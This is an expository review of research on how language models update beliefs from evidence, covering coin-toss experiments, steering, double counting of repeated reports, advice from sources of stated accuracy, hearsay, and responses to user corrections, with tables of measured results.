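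In a 1992 paper on human confidence, the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky drew a similar distinction between the strength of evidence, which is how extreme it looks, and its weight, which for a sample depends on its size. They argued that people's confidence follows strength more than weight. Strength in their sense differs from the likelihood ratio, which depends on both strength and weight. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 percent of the time. Four heads in five tosses look more extreme than 18 in 33, but heads outnumber tails by three in both samples, so both favour the 60 percent rate by the same ratio, (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4. Someone who looks mainly at the proportion of heads will be too confident after the five tosses, too cautious after the 33, or both.

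### Biased priors and a fading memory

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of language models on this problem in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They gave open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, a sentence to continue, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and recorded the token probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Across 50 wordings, every model favoured heads before it was given any toss results.

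Telling the models how the coins were biased helped little. When the prompt said that the coins land heads some percentage of the time, models without instruction tuning still put the probability of heads at roughly 60 to 80 percent, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated figure was 0 or 100 percent. Listing the outcomes of tosses in the prompt had much more effect. As few as three outcomes brought Llama 3.1 8B significantly closer to the true rate, and a hundred brought it closer still but did not close the gap. Greater size did not help the Pythia models either, as the version with 12 billion parameters mostly ended up further from the true rate than the smaller ones.

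Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of their errors come from bad priors. They tested this with a series of 100 coin tosses in which the probability of heads dropped from 75 to 25 percent halfway through. The models adjusted to the change faster than an observer who counted all tosses equally would. A modified rule described them better: before each new toss, it multiplies the existing counts of heads and tails by a number γ slightly below 1, so that older tosses count less.

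Fading limits the weight of a belief. If γ were 0.9, for example, the faded counts could never add up to more than 10, so a record of a thousand tosses would count for no more than ten fresh ones. Someone who suspects that the coin may change, as it did in this experiment, should discount old tosses, but the same discount is over-updating if the coin is fixed. A bare list of outcomes doesn't specify whether the coin can change, so the good fit doesn't settle whether the models weigh evidence correctly.

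### Measuring the weight of a belief

The prompt in Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Same Answer, Different Future*, removes the ambiguity by stating that the coin has a fixed probability and that the tosses are independent. The researchers then set a belief about the coin by one of six routes:

- **Shown.** The prompt contains a record of 8 to 64 tosses, written out as H and T.
- **Summarized.** The prompt gives only the number of heads and tails in such a record.
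- **Told.** A source, described with its past accuracy, reports the probability of heads.
- **Instructed.** The prompt tells the model to assume a certain probability, in the strongest version whatever it observes.
- **Steered.** The researchers add a vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, to push its prediction towards heads or tails.
- **Transplanted.** They copy the activations from the end of a long record into a short one.

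The order of the tosses carries no information about a coin whose bias is fixed, so a full record of the tosses and a count of heads and tails are the same evidence. A model that follows Bayes' rule should be equally confident after seeing either.

For each belief, the researchers measured the model's confidence in two ways. The continuation is the token probability of H as the next outcome in the series. The estimate is the number the model gives when asked for either the expected count of heads in the next hundred tosses or the probability that the next toss lands heads. All of these measurements should agree. The researchers then added new tosses, usually sixteen with either 25 or 75 percent heads, and measured the confidence again.

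To extract the weight, they fitted a straight-line equation to the results:

posterior = c + a × π + S × κ

Here π is the proportion of heads in the old evidence and κ the proportion in the new. The slope a shows how much the old evidence still affects the answer, and S shows how much the new evidence affects it. With m new tosses, the weight of the old belief is

w = m × a / S

For a Bayesian observer, the formula correctly gives the number of old tosses. After n old tosses and m new ones, the rule at the start of this section becomes (1 + nπ + mκ) / (n + m + 2), so a is n/(n + m + 2), S is m/(n + m + 2), and w is exactly n. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 0.780, S is 0.195, and w is 16 × 0.780 / 0.195 = 64.

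Because w is a ratio, it stays the same when both slopes shrink by the same factor. This would happen with a model that has learned that real coins are nearly fair, which might start with a prior worth 50 tosses instead of 2. It would also happen with a model that squeezes all its answers towards the middle of the scale. A reasonable prior or an odd way of reporting numbers therefore doesn't count against a model.

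### What 64 tosses were worth

Li and colleagues applied the method to nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The models answered without reasoning first. The table gives the weight of 64 tosses when the models were asked about the next toss. The correct value for every entry is 64.

| Model | Record of 64 tosses | Summary of 64 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 13 |
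| Gemma-3-12B | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 |

Asking for the expected count in the next hundred tosses changed the weights, even though the right answer stayed the same. Qwen3-32B then gave the record a weight of 24 and the summary a weight of 128, while Qwen3.5-397B gave the record 20 and the summary 9. Across both questions, the weight given to 64 tosses ranged from 20 to 53 when they were presented as a record and from 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary.

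A weight below 64 means that new evidence moves the model too far. Suppose half of the 64 old tosses landed heads, and then 12 of 16 new ones do. The correct answer is 45/82, or 0.549. An observer who gave the old tosses a weight of 20 would answer 23/38, or 0.605, which is more than twice as far from 0.5 as the correct answer. With a weight of 151, the answer would be 0.524, about half as far from 0.5 as it should be. By this measure, every model over-updated after a record. After a summary, some over-updated and others under-updated.

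The weight compares the effect of old evidence with that of new, so on its own it is a poor measure of how far an estimate moves. Among the records matched with summaries, Llama-3.1-8B's estimate was only 0.08 higher after new tosses with 75 percent heads than after new tosses with 25 percent, while Bayes' rule requires a difference of 0.098. The weight was still low because the old tosses affected the estimate even less. Over-updating is clearer in the three largest models, whose estimates changed with the new tosses at a slope of 0.32 to 0.38. The correct slope is 0.20.

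The larger models' weights were no closer to 64. The weights were off by an average factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three larger ones. Layout had a large effect. When 16 new tosses followed a record of 64 on a separate line with a short heading, Llama-3.1-8B's continuation shifted with a slope of 0.36, nearly twice the correct value. When the same tosses extended the old line, the slope was zero, meaning the model ignored them. For Qwen3-8B, the two slopes were 0.71 and 0.08.

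The results also depend on how confidence is measured. In Llama-3.1-8B, a stated rate had almost no effect on the continuation (a slope of 0.01) but almost fully determined the estimate (0.99). A record of 64 tosses strongly affected the continuation (0.74) but barely changed the estimate (0.02). Gupta and colleagues measured only continuations, and Li and colleagues suggest this as one reason the 2025 models seemed unaffected by a stated bias. The bias may have affected those models in ways that their continuations didn't show. The two measures were closer together in the larger models.

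### When the model writes the count down

Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B weighed the evidence differently when they could reason in text before answering. When they answered directly, they gave 64 tosses a weight of 17 to 30 if the tosses were presented as a record, and 16 to 107 if they were presented as a summary. After reasoning, they gave them a weight of 58 to 67 in either form.

In between 94 and 99 percent of the reasoning texts written after new tosses, the models counted the old heads and tails, added the new ones, and divided. Their errors came from miscounting, which carried through to the final answers. Qwen3.8-27B miscounted by enough to change the answer in 183 texts, and in 179 of those it gave the answer that matched its wrong count. Counting also took many tokens. Depending on the model, the median was about 1,900 to 11,100 tokens for a record of 64 tosses, and less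 than half that for a summary.

Li and colleagues take this as support for their explanation of the whole pattern, which is that the models keep no running count of the evidence behind a belief. Each time a model answers, it recovers what evidence it can from the earlier text, and how much it recovers depends on the layout and the question. A further test on Llama-3.1-8B fits this account. When the researchers blocked the later parts of the prompt from attending to the first 48 of 64 tosses, the record's effect on the prediction fell to 34 percent of its former size, and its weight fell to 29 percent. The model had processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view, but that did not preserve the weight of the hidden tosses. The evidence is behavioural, though, and nobody has yet traced the mechanism inside the network.

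Three current proprietary models came much closer to the right answer. The researchers could read only these models' replies, so their figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table above.

- **GPT-6 Sol**, with reasoning switched off, gave a record of 64 tosses a weight of 67 to 72, but a summary only 39 to 49. It therefore over-updates after a summary.
- **Gemini 4 Argon** gave both forms a weight of 58 to 64. Its reasoning was also switched off, although it still used some reasoning tokens on 5 percent of the prompts.
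- **Claude Opus 5.5** gave both forms 66. Its reasoning cannot be switched off, and it reasoned on 98 percent of the prompts, with a median of 156 tokens.

Claude Opus 5.5 probably succeeds for the same reason as the reasoning Qwen models. The other two are harder to interpret, since we can't tell from a reply what computation came before it. Their results still show that the open models' large errors are not a fixed feature of language models, since those errors have nearly vanished on this task in some of the newest models.

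### Beliefs set by steering

A steering vector can change a model's answer without giving it any evidence, so it is useful for testing whether the answer can change independently of the weight of evidence behind it. Li and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between records with 75 and 25 percent heads, then added it once at the end of a record of sixteen tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this shifted the next-toss prediction by about as much as a real difference in the tosses would, and in one setting by more.

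After sixteen new tosses, Llama-3.1-8B kept at most 12 percent of the steered difference, and Qwen3-8B kept at most 24 percent. When the difference came from real records of the same length, the two models kept 42 and 43 percent, while Bayes' rule would keep 53 percent. A passage of the same length about a town library left the steered prediction in place, so the loss came from the new tosses and not simply from distance.

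The result didn't carry over to Qwen3.8-27B, which kept 40 percent of a steered difference that matched the real one in size, compared with 29 percent after real tosses. This model is newer and has a different architecture, in which most layers carry a compressed memory forward instead of looking back at the earlier text. One model isn't enough to tell which difference matters. The researchers also tried to steer the weight itself in two models, and failed in both. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the difference between long and short records to a short one left its weight at 3 to 5 tosses, while the long record was worth 17. Someone who uses steering to correct a model's belief would do well to add contrary evidence and check the answer again, since the immediate answer can be perfect and still not last.

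### One observation reported several times

So far each toss has appeared once, but in ordinary use a model often receives the same observation many times, as when ten websites reprint one news agency's story. A copy should not change the odds further, and a model that treats it as a new, independent report is double counting.

When Li and colleagues changed the layout of a coin experiment by dividing a record of 64 tosses into eight sessions under separate headings, the record's weight in Qwen3.8-27B's continuation fell from 28 to 9. Fouilhé and colleagues had also found that printing a false statement twice made the Pythia models much more likely to follow it. Several studies from the autumn of 2026 examine repetition directly.

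In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) varied how a set of documents was grouped into separate pieces of evidence. Over 104,402 trials with six publicly available models, dividing one piece into several without changing its content raised its measured effect by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging independent pieces lowered their measured effect by 9 to 32 points. Both errors matter in practice, because software that removes duplicates can also throw away independent confirmation.

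*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) used false stories about invented people, so the models could have no prior knowledge of them. A model had to judge each story true, false or unsure. The open model phi4 called the stories true 33 percent of the time after one report and 96 percent after three identical copies. Gemini Pro went from 11 to 59 percent with copies, and to 100 percent with three differently worded reports. The higher figure for differently worded reports is at least in the right direction, since different wording makes it somewhat more likely that the reports were written separately. Even identical copies might carry a little information if several editors had checked the story before printing it.

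To rule out such readings, the researchers added a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source, so extra copies should have had no effect. The note lowered acceptance in Gemini's Flash model from near 100 percent to 79 percent with three copies and 20 percent with ten. It made no significant difference to phi4 or Llama 3.2. The note also had no effect on Flash when the reports had different wording.

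Models that ignore such a note may still understand it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested separately whether a model could identify a fact about its sources, such as a shared origin, and whether that fact influenced its judgment. They found that a model could identify the fact without using it. In two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, adding an explicit principle for weighting the evidence raised sensitivity to the sources' reliability by 39 and 47 percentage points, compared with listing the evidence in a structured record. A 9-billion-parameter model showed no comparable response, but changed how it treated evidence of shared origin.

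None of these designs gives a numerical answer for the most common case, in which reports share a source but are not exact copies. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) provides one. Each problem has a hidden fact with two possible values and two sources that each issue three reports. A source may have the wrong value, and each report may misstate its source's value. Each report has a 65 percent chance of being right. The three reports from a source are effectively independent if all the errors arise in the reports, and are copies if all the errors arise in the source. The prompt gives the model all these probabilities and the shared origin of the reports.

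The table shows how much three agreeing reports from one source are worth, in units of one independent report, as their correctness becomes more correlated. The last column gives the weight Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them, estimated from its answers.

| Correlation | Second report adds | Third report adds | Correct total | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
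| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

When the reports were pure copies, Claude Haiku 5.5 treated one observation reported three times as almost exactly three observations. Two open models overcounted further, with Qwen2.5-32B treating it as 3.4 observations and Gemma-3-27B as 5.5. GPT-6 Luna gave the evidence too little weight and often just repeated the prior, which was the most common match for its answers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers within 0.001 of the exact posterior in all but one or two of 2,976 problems.

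Some models count one observation reported twice as two, and others don't. Reasoning is the most likely explanation, because the two accurate models reasoned before answering, while the others had reasoning switched off or had no reasoning mode. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. In a smaller check that also supports this explanation, Shao and colleagues told Claude Haiku 5.5 not to write out any working on 998 of the problems, and the number of nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75. They ran this check later than the main experiment, so other causes may have contributed to the drop.

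A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. When the reports were pure copies, this worked well on Claude Haiku 5.5, whose typical error fell from about 18 percentage points to 3. When the reports were independent, the instruction hurt accuracy by making the model discard two thirds of the evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been right without the instruction, followed it exactly and ended up with a typical error of 21 points. A note explaining that copies add nothing but that new reports from the same source may add something did almost no damage to any of the four proprietary models, but it also corrected Claude Haiku 5.5 much less.

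Training may be a better remedy than prompting. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on problems where some reports were new observations and others merely relayed old ones. After standard training towards the correct posteriors, the log odds still drifted by about 1 on average over eight relays that each quoted the model's own previous confidence. That is enough to take a confidence of 0.5 to 0.73 with no new evidence. A second form of training also penalized the model for changing its answer after a relay, and for reacting differently to the same new observation after different histories. It reduced the drift by 89 to 91 percent.

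A model could achieve that by never updating, so Huang and colleagues compared relays with new observations that displayed the same author and outcome. If the difference between a model's two responses matched the Bayesian difference, the slope would be 1. The slope rose from 0.03 to 0.78 in Qwen3-4B and from 0.07 to 0.77 in Phi-4-mini. The models had learned to distinguish the two kinds of report, at least in artificial problems that include the source of every report.

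### Evidence that cannot be counted

That condition applies to nearly all the experiments in this section. The prompt gives the model all the information it needs, either directly or as data to count. A model that recognizes a textbook problem can then apply the formula, as the reasoning models did. Their success shows that they can combine evidence once they know its strength, but it doesn't show how well they judge the strength of a news report, a medical study or a rumour.

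Even small departures from counted evidence lead models to answers that differ from the exact posterior. In one variant, Shao and colleagues reused 998 problems but replaced the exact correlation with one of four verbal levels. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had both matched the exact posterior in all 998 original problems. With the verbal levels, Claude Opus 5.5 matched it in 319 and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. The answers that didn't match may be just as reasonable, because the models had to guess what the words meant.

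The reasoning models in the coin study had a similar difficulty when the old evidence was a source's claim instead of a set of tosses. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source once it had seen new tosses. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right, and Qwen3.5-122B was about equally likely to ignore the source or to mix the source's figure with the tosses. When all the evidence was tosses, these three models nearly always pooled the counts. A source's claim has no count to pool, so each model had to make its own assumptions about how far to trust the source.

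## Experiments with advice from sources of stated reliability

An experimenter can settle how far a source deserves trust by stating how often it is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time picks A. Like the alarm in the bearing example, this advice has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, in favour of A. An adviser with accuracy q supplies a likelihood ratio of

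q / (1 − q)

A model with a confidence of 0.7 in B has odds of 2.33. If this adviser disagrees, the odds fall to 0.58 and the confidence to 0.37. If the adviser agrees, the odds rise to 9.33 and the confidence to 0.90. When an adviser disagrees, a rational model should abandon its answer exactly when the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence. An adviser with an accuracy of 50 percent is no better than a coin toss and should not change the model's confidence.

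With four options the formula changes, because there are three wrong answers. If the adviser's errors are spread evenly among them, the likelihood ratio between the adviser's pick and any other option is q divided by (1 − q)/3. The ratio is 1 at 25 percent accuracy and 3.7 at 55 percent.

### An adviser that did not exist

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues based an experiment on this formula in their July 2025 preprint, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. The figures below come from the preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in April 2026 as "Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs".

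The main task was to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. After the model answered, a second prompt described an adviser, another language model trained on the same dataset, with a stated chance of being right that ranged from 50 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The prompt then gave the adviser's answer and asked for a final choice. The researchers invented the adviser and used three conditions, in which its answer agreed with the model's, opposed it, or was replaced by "xx" (neutral advice).

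The researchers also varied whether the model could see its own first answer. The second prompt repeated the answer in the shown condition and replaced it with "xx" in the hidden condition. The researchers had recorded the model's initial confidence in both conditions, so they knew its prior even when the answer was hidden. This is the design's great advantage over experiments with human volunteers, who can't be made to forget a choice on demand.

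Crossing these factors gave 36 versions of each question, and the researchers tested Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on every version of 2,000 questions. They measured its confidence from the token probabilities of the two answer letters, rescaled to match the model's accuracy on separate questions. They calculated the correct posterior, that of an ideal observer, by applying Bayes' rule to the model's own prior and the adviser's stated accuracy. The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below that posterior, on average.

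| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Supporting | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposing | −0.30 | +0.09 |

When its answer was hidden and it received no advice, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly correct, so the second prompt did not distort it by itself. Opposing advice lowered its confidence by 2.58 times the correct amount on average, while supporting advice raised it by 1.095 times the correct amount.

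### Stubborn and oversensitive at once

Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect on Gemma, raising its confidence by about 0.21 even though the answer contained no new information about the city. At a prior of 0.7, it would take agreement from an adviser that is right 81 percent of the time to justify such a rise. Kumaran and colleagues call this effect choice-supportive bias, psychologists' term for people's tendency to think better of an option because they chose it. When the advice opposed its answer, Gemma switched in 85.0 percent of cases if the answer was hidden, but in only 39.2 percent if it was visible. With a visible answer and neutral advice, it never switched.

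A model can be too hard to move and still overreact to advice, because the two errors have different causes. Seeing its earlier answer raises the model's confidence, and contrary advice lowers it too much. When both are present, as in any ordinary conversation where someone disagrees with the model, the result depends on which effect is larger. For Gemma 3 12B, the boost from seeing the earlier answer was slightly larger. Even with the average boost subtracted, opposing advice moved confidence twice as far as it should have.

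In the larger Gemma 3 27B, the errors cancelled almost completely when the advice opposed a visible answer, leaving an average gap of 0.007 from the ideal observer. When the answer was hidden, the average gap was −0.338. Testing only the visible condition would therefore have made the model's updating look nearly ideal.

Three further experiments narrowed down the cause of the boost:

- **Copying.** The model might simply repeat the letter it sees. The researchers asked which of two numbers was even, which Gemma always got right, and then displayed a wrong answer as its own. It changed that answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when the displayed answer was its real one, so it was still processing the question.
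- **Text over memory.** Perhaps the answer in the prompt outweighed knowledge stored in the network. The researchers invented cities and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the information was in the text. The bias was about as large as before.
- **Ownership.** When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size, the bias disappeared. Gemma switched 33.2 percent of the time with the answer visible and 31.3 percent with it hidden.

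The last result matters most because it weakens a reasonable defence of models trusting their earlier answers. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so an earlier answer is additional evidence of what the model knows and deserves some weight. But a similar model's answer should then deserve weight too, and Gemma gave it none. The comparison is imperfect, since the prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown. The result does agree with the independent finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models are more confident in an answer when it appears in their own turn. The size of the effect is less settled. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, 2025) reports that the bias varies greatly with how the prompt is constructed and may be weaker in larger models.

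### The other models

| Model | Rise from seeing own answer | Opposing advice, ratio to correct update | Supporting advice, ratio to correct update | Switched under opposing advice, hidden / shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.21 | 2.58 | 1.095 | 85.0% / 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.20 | 3.40 | 1.26 | 73.8% / 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 2.44 | 1.08 | 87.9% / 83.8% |
| o1-preview | not measured | not measured | not measured | 81.8% / 36.2% |

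OpenAI doesn't expose o1-preview's token probabilities, so the researchers could count only its switches, on 150 questions per condition. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, did not follow the advice at all. GPT-4o's ratio needs careful interpretation because its confidence was already 0.154 too low in the hidden condition with neutral advice. About half of its 0.312 shortfall under opposing advice may therefore come from the second prompt rather than the advice.

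These models are old (GPT-4o and o1-preview date from 2024, Gemma 3 from March 2025), and a current reasoning model may well recognize the problem and apply the formula, as several did with coin tosses. But o1-preview also reasoned before answering, and it still switched less than half as often when it could see its first answer.

### Whether the ideal observer is the right standard

Kumaran and colleagues take the large difference between the two headline ratios as evidence against plain sycophancy, which they expect to inflate responses to supporting and opposing advice alike. But the ratios compare changes in probability, and a confident model's probability has little room to rise and a lot of room to fall. Suppose a model at 0.9 treats every 80 percent adviser as having a likelihood ratio of 16 instead of 4, whichever side the adviser takes. Supporting advice then raises its confidence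 by 0.093 when 0.073 is correct, a ratio of 1.28. Opposing advice lowers it by 0.540 when 0.208 is correct, a ratio of 2.60. Exaggerating all advice equally therefore produces most of the reported gap. The results are strong evidence that these models overreact to opposing advice, but much weaker evidence that they overreact only to opposing advice.

A model may also doubt the accuracy figure. The prompt gives no evidence for it, and in this experiment it was made up. If a model thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the adviser is right 80 percent of the time and a 30 percent chance that the adviser is guessing, the effective accuracy is 0.71. From 0.7, the correct posterior after disagreement is then 0.49 instead of 0.37. Such doubt justifies a smaller update, so the observed overreaction is even larger relative to the correct posterior.

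The overreaction would be rational only if the adviser were more accurate than stated. Gemma's switching shows how much more accurate. A rational model switches when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence, so the confidence at which it switches half the time equals the accuracy it is acting on. With its answer hidden, Gemma's switching point was 0.77 for a 50 percent adviser, 0.92 for a 60 percent adviser and 0.96 for a 70 percent adviser. It therefore acted as if the advice had likelihood ratios of 3.3, 11.5 and 24, while the stated accuracies imply ratios of 1, 1.5 and 2.3.

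It is defensible to adjust the lowest figure upward somewhat, because a model trained on the same data would probably do better than chance and people don't usually pass on advice that they consider worthless. But Gemma itself was right only about three quarters of the time on this task, and doubts about the stated figure can't reasonably justify treating a 60 percent adviser as a 92 percent one. The response to the 50 percent adviser looks more like the effect of simply mentioning an answer. Kortukov and colleagues had found that naming a wrong answer under the label "Unrelated text" made a model more likely to give it, and here the adviser's letter appears in the prompt just before the model has to produce a letter.

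The formula also assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, which is doubtful when both are language models trained on the same data. Suppose the model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the adviser answers 80 correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the adviser should be right on 56 of the model's 70 correct answers. In the columns for shared mistakes, that number is 63.

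| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 63 |
| Only the adviser right | 24 | 17 |
| Only the model right | 14 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 13 |
| Correct confidence after disagreement | 14/38 = 0.37 | 7/24 = 0.29 |
| Correct confidence after agreement | 56/62 = 0.90 | 63/76 = 0.83 |

If this adviser and the model share mistakes, the adviser's agreement is weaker evidence, and its disagreement is stronger evidence only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence. The experiment counted this same asymmetry as an error. When a 60 percent accurate adviser disagrees with a model at 0.7 confidence, shared mistakes of a similar size raise the correct posterior from 0.61 to 0.66, so the model should lower its confidence less. Shared mistakes therefore can't explain the excessive switching, which occurred when the adviser was less accurate than Gemma was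 confident.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) concludes that token probabilities follow the evidence for an answer, whereas stated confidence follows the model's readiness to commit to it. If so, the ratios above may not apply to a model that states its confidence as a percentage.

### The same content in different words

Outside the laboratory, a source rarely comes with an accuracy figure, so readers have to infer reliability from the wording and what they know about the speaker. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested the simplest version of this. Each item had a short scene, a statement about it, and an extra sentence that human annotators had marked as making the statement more or less likely. For example, if people are holding umbrellas on wet ground, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby weakens that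 conclusion. The extra sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Models gave the statement's probability as a percentage, in a separate call for each prior and posterior.

When the sentence was presented as something learned, confidence moved in the annotated direction for all 15 combinations of model and settings, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points on average. Presenting it as hearsay reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of them, but gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B showed no reliable reduction. GPT-6.1 Sol's confidence moved 25.3 points when the sentence was presented as something learned and 5.4 points less when it was presented as hearsay. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the movement was 22.0 points and the reduction 3.1.

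Jhang makes no claim about the right size for these updates, since the annotators recorded only a direction. Even so, the relative reduction has a meaning. If a report matters only through what it indicates about the fact reported, then

movement after the report / movement after the fact = (r − b) / (1 − b)

where b is the probability of the fact before the report and r its probability afterwards. For a fact that nobody expected, b is near zero and the ratio is simply r. GPT-6.1 Sol's movement shrank by 21 percent, so it behaved roughly as if an anonymous remark were 79 percent likely to be true. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 the figure is about 86 percent. That is rather trusting, though not absurd for remarks about everyday scenes that nobody has a motive to lie about.

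Hearsay also increased the share of items on which the model moved the wrong way, from 9.2 to 11.7 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3 to 22.1 percent for the small open model OLMo-2. Jhang interprets this as a change in the direction of updating and not just a discount, but noise alone may explain it. Stated percentages vary from call to call, by 7.7 points on average for OLMo-2, and when the real movement shrinks, the same noise flips its sign more often. The discount was also uneven, which an average can hide. In OLMo-2, hearsay cut the effect of supporting sentences from 14.4 to 4.7 points but left the effect of opposing ones at about 26. In GPT-6.1 Sol, the larger cut was to opposing sentences, from 24.7 to 16.5.

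"Someone said" is only one of many ways to weaken a claim. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), sorts such phrasings by form, by the kind of evidence they cite, by how certain the speaker sounds and by tone. It measures how often models went along with about 66,000 generated expressions of belief with similar factual content. Counterfactuals, reports of what somebody believes, and hesitant wording were among the least convincing. This ordering is mostly sensible. For example, a counterfactual such as "if the meeting were on Tuesday" doesn't assert that the meeting is on Tuesday, so it should hardly change a reader's confidence. Larger models followed the text less than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models less than untuned ones. But without a known likelihood ratio, lower compliance could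 mean better judgment or just greater reliance on memory.

Models also take cues from who provides the information. In *Whose Facts Win?* (ACL 2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave models two conflicting documents and varied the source named for each. They invented the sources so that a model's associations with a particular newspaper or agency could not affect the result. According to Jhang's summary, models favoured institutions over private individuals and social media accounts. Repeating the less credible source's information reversed this preference.

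Several weak sources can legitimately outweigh a strong one. Two independent advisers who are each 70 percent accurate have a combined likelihood ratio of 5.4, compared with 4 for a single adviser who is 80 percent accurate. But repeating a claim doesn't add an independent adviser, so the reversal is the same double counting seen with copied reports, and here it was strong enough to override a judgment about credibility. Schuster and colleagues propose a method that reduced this repetition bias by up to 79.2 percent while preserving at least 72.5 percent of the original preferences.

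Models' preference for institutions doesn't show that they can tell which sources are reliable. Jhang cites a large 2026 test by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which models were close to chance at identifying reliable sources and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

### Accepting good corrections and rejecting bad ones

Users of a model need to know whether advice makes its answers better or worse. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) measured this on 600 four-option questions. When a model's first answer was right, a user suggested a wrong option, and the researchers counted how often the model abandoned the right answer. When the first answer was wrong, the user suggested the right option, and they counted how often the model adopted it. Selectivity is the rate of adopting right answers minus the rate of abandoning them. For the seven models listed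 above the three small ones in the table, the researchers reanalysed published records.

| Model | Left a right answer (%) | Accepted a right correction (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 79.9 | 71.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.4 | 82.2 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7 | 59.0 | 54.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6 | 99.8 | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.9 | 43.4 | 33.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9 | 31.6 | 27.7 |
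| Mistral 7B | 62.2 | 75.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.9 | 70.5 | 45.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9 | 35.8 | −14.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Neither the rate of accepting corrections nor the rate of resisting bad advice means much alone. SmolLM3-3B accepted every correction only because it accepted every suggestion, while GPT-4o-mini resisted nearly all the bad advice but also most of the good advice.

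A user's suggestion is worded the same way whether it is right or wrong, so the model has to use its own knowledge to distinguish the two. A Bayesian model gives both suggestions the same likelihood ratio, so its selectivity comes entirely from its prior. On a two-way question, a model that treats the user as 80 percent reliable will reject every wrong suggestion and accept every right one if its confidence is 0.95 in its right answers and 0.6 in its wrong ones. If its confidence is 0.9 in both cases, it will reject every suggestion. High selectivity therefore requires both a confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones and an update that uses this difference, and a low score doesn't show which is missing.

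A score of zero is also not quite neutral, because leaving a right answer for any other option counts as a failure, while only switching to the right option counts as an accepted correction. A model that ignored the advice and picked again at random would leave right answers 75 percent of the time and reach them 25 percent of the time, for a score of −50. Gemma3-4B's negative score may therefore reflect instability more than a preference for bad advice. It was consistent in accepting or refusing a right correction across three phrasings of the suggestion on only 7.8 percent of questions.

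The researchers also compared a user's bare doubt with a claim that an expert or a textbook disagreed. Gemma3-4B abandoned right answers 36.5 percentage points more often after the appeal to authority than after bare doubt, whereas Qwen3-4B responded similarly to both. Some extra change in response to experts is reasonable, since they are right more often than doubtful users, but the experiment can't show how much because it didn't state the source's accuracy. Separating the effect of a source's reliability from that of its social standing requires the experiments that replace the user with another speaker.

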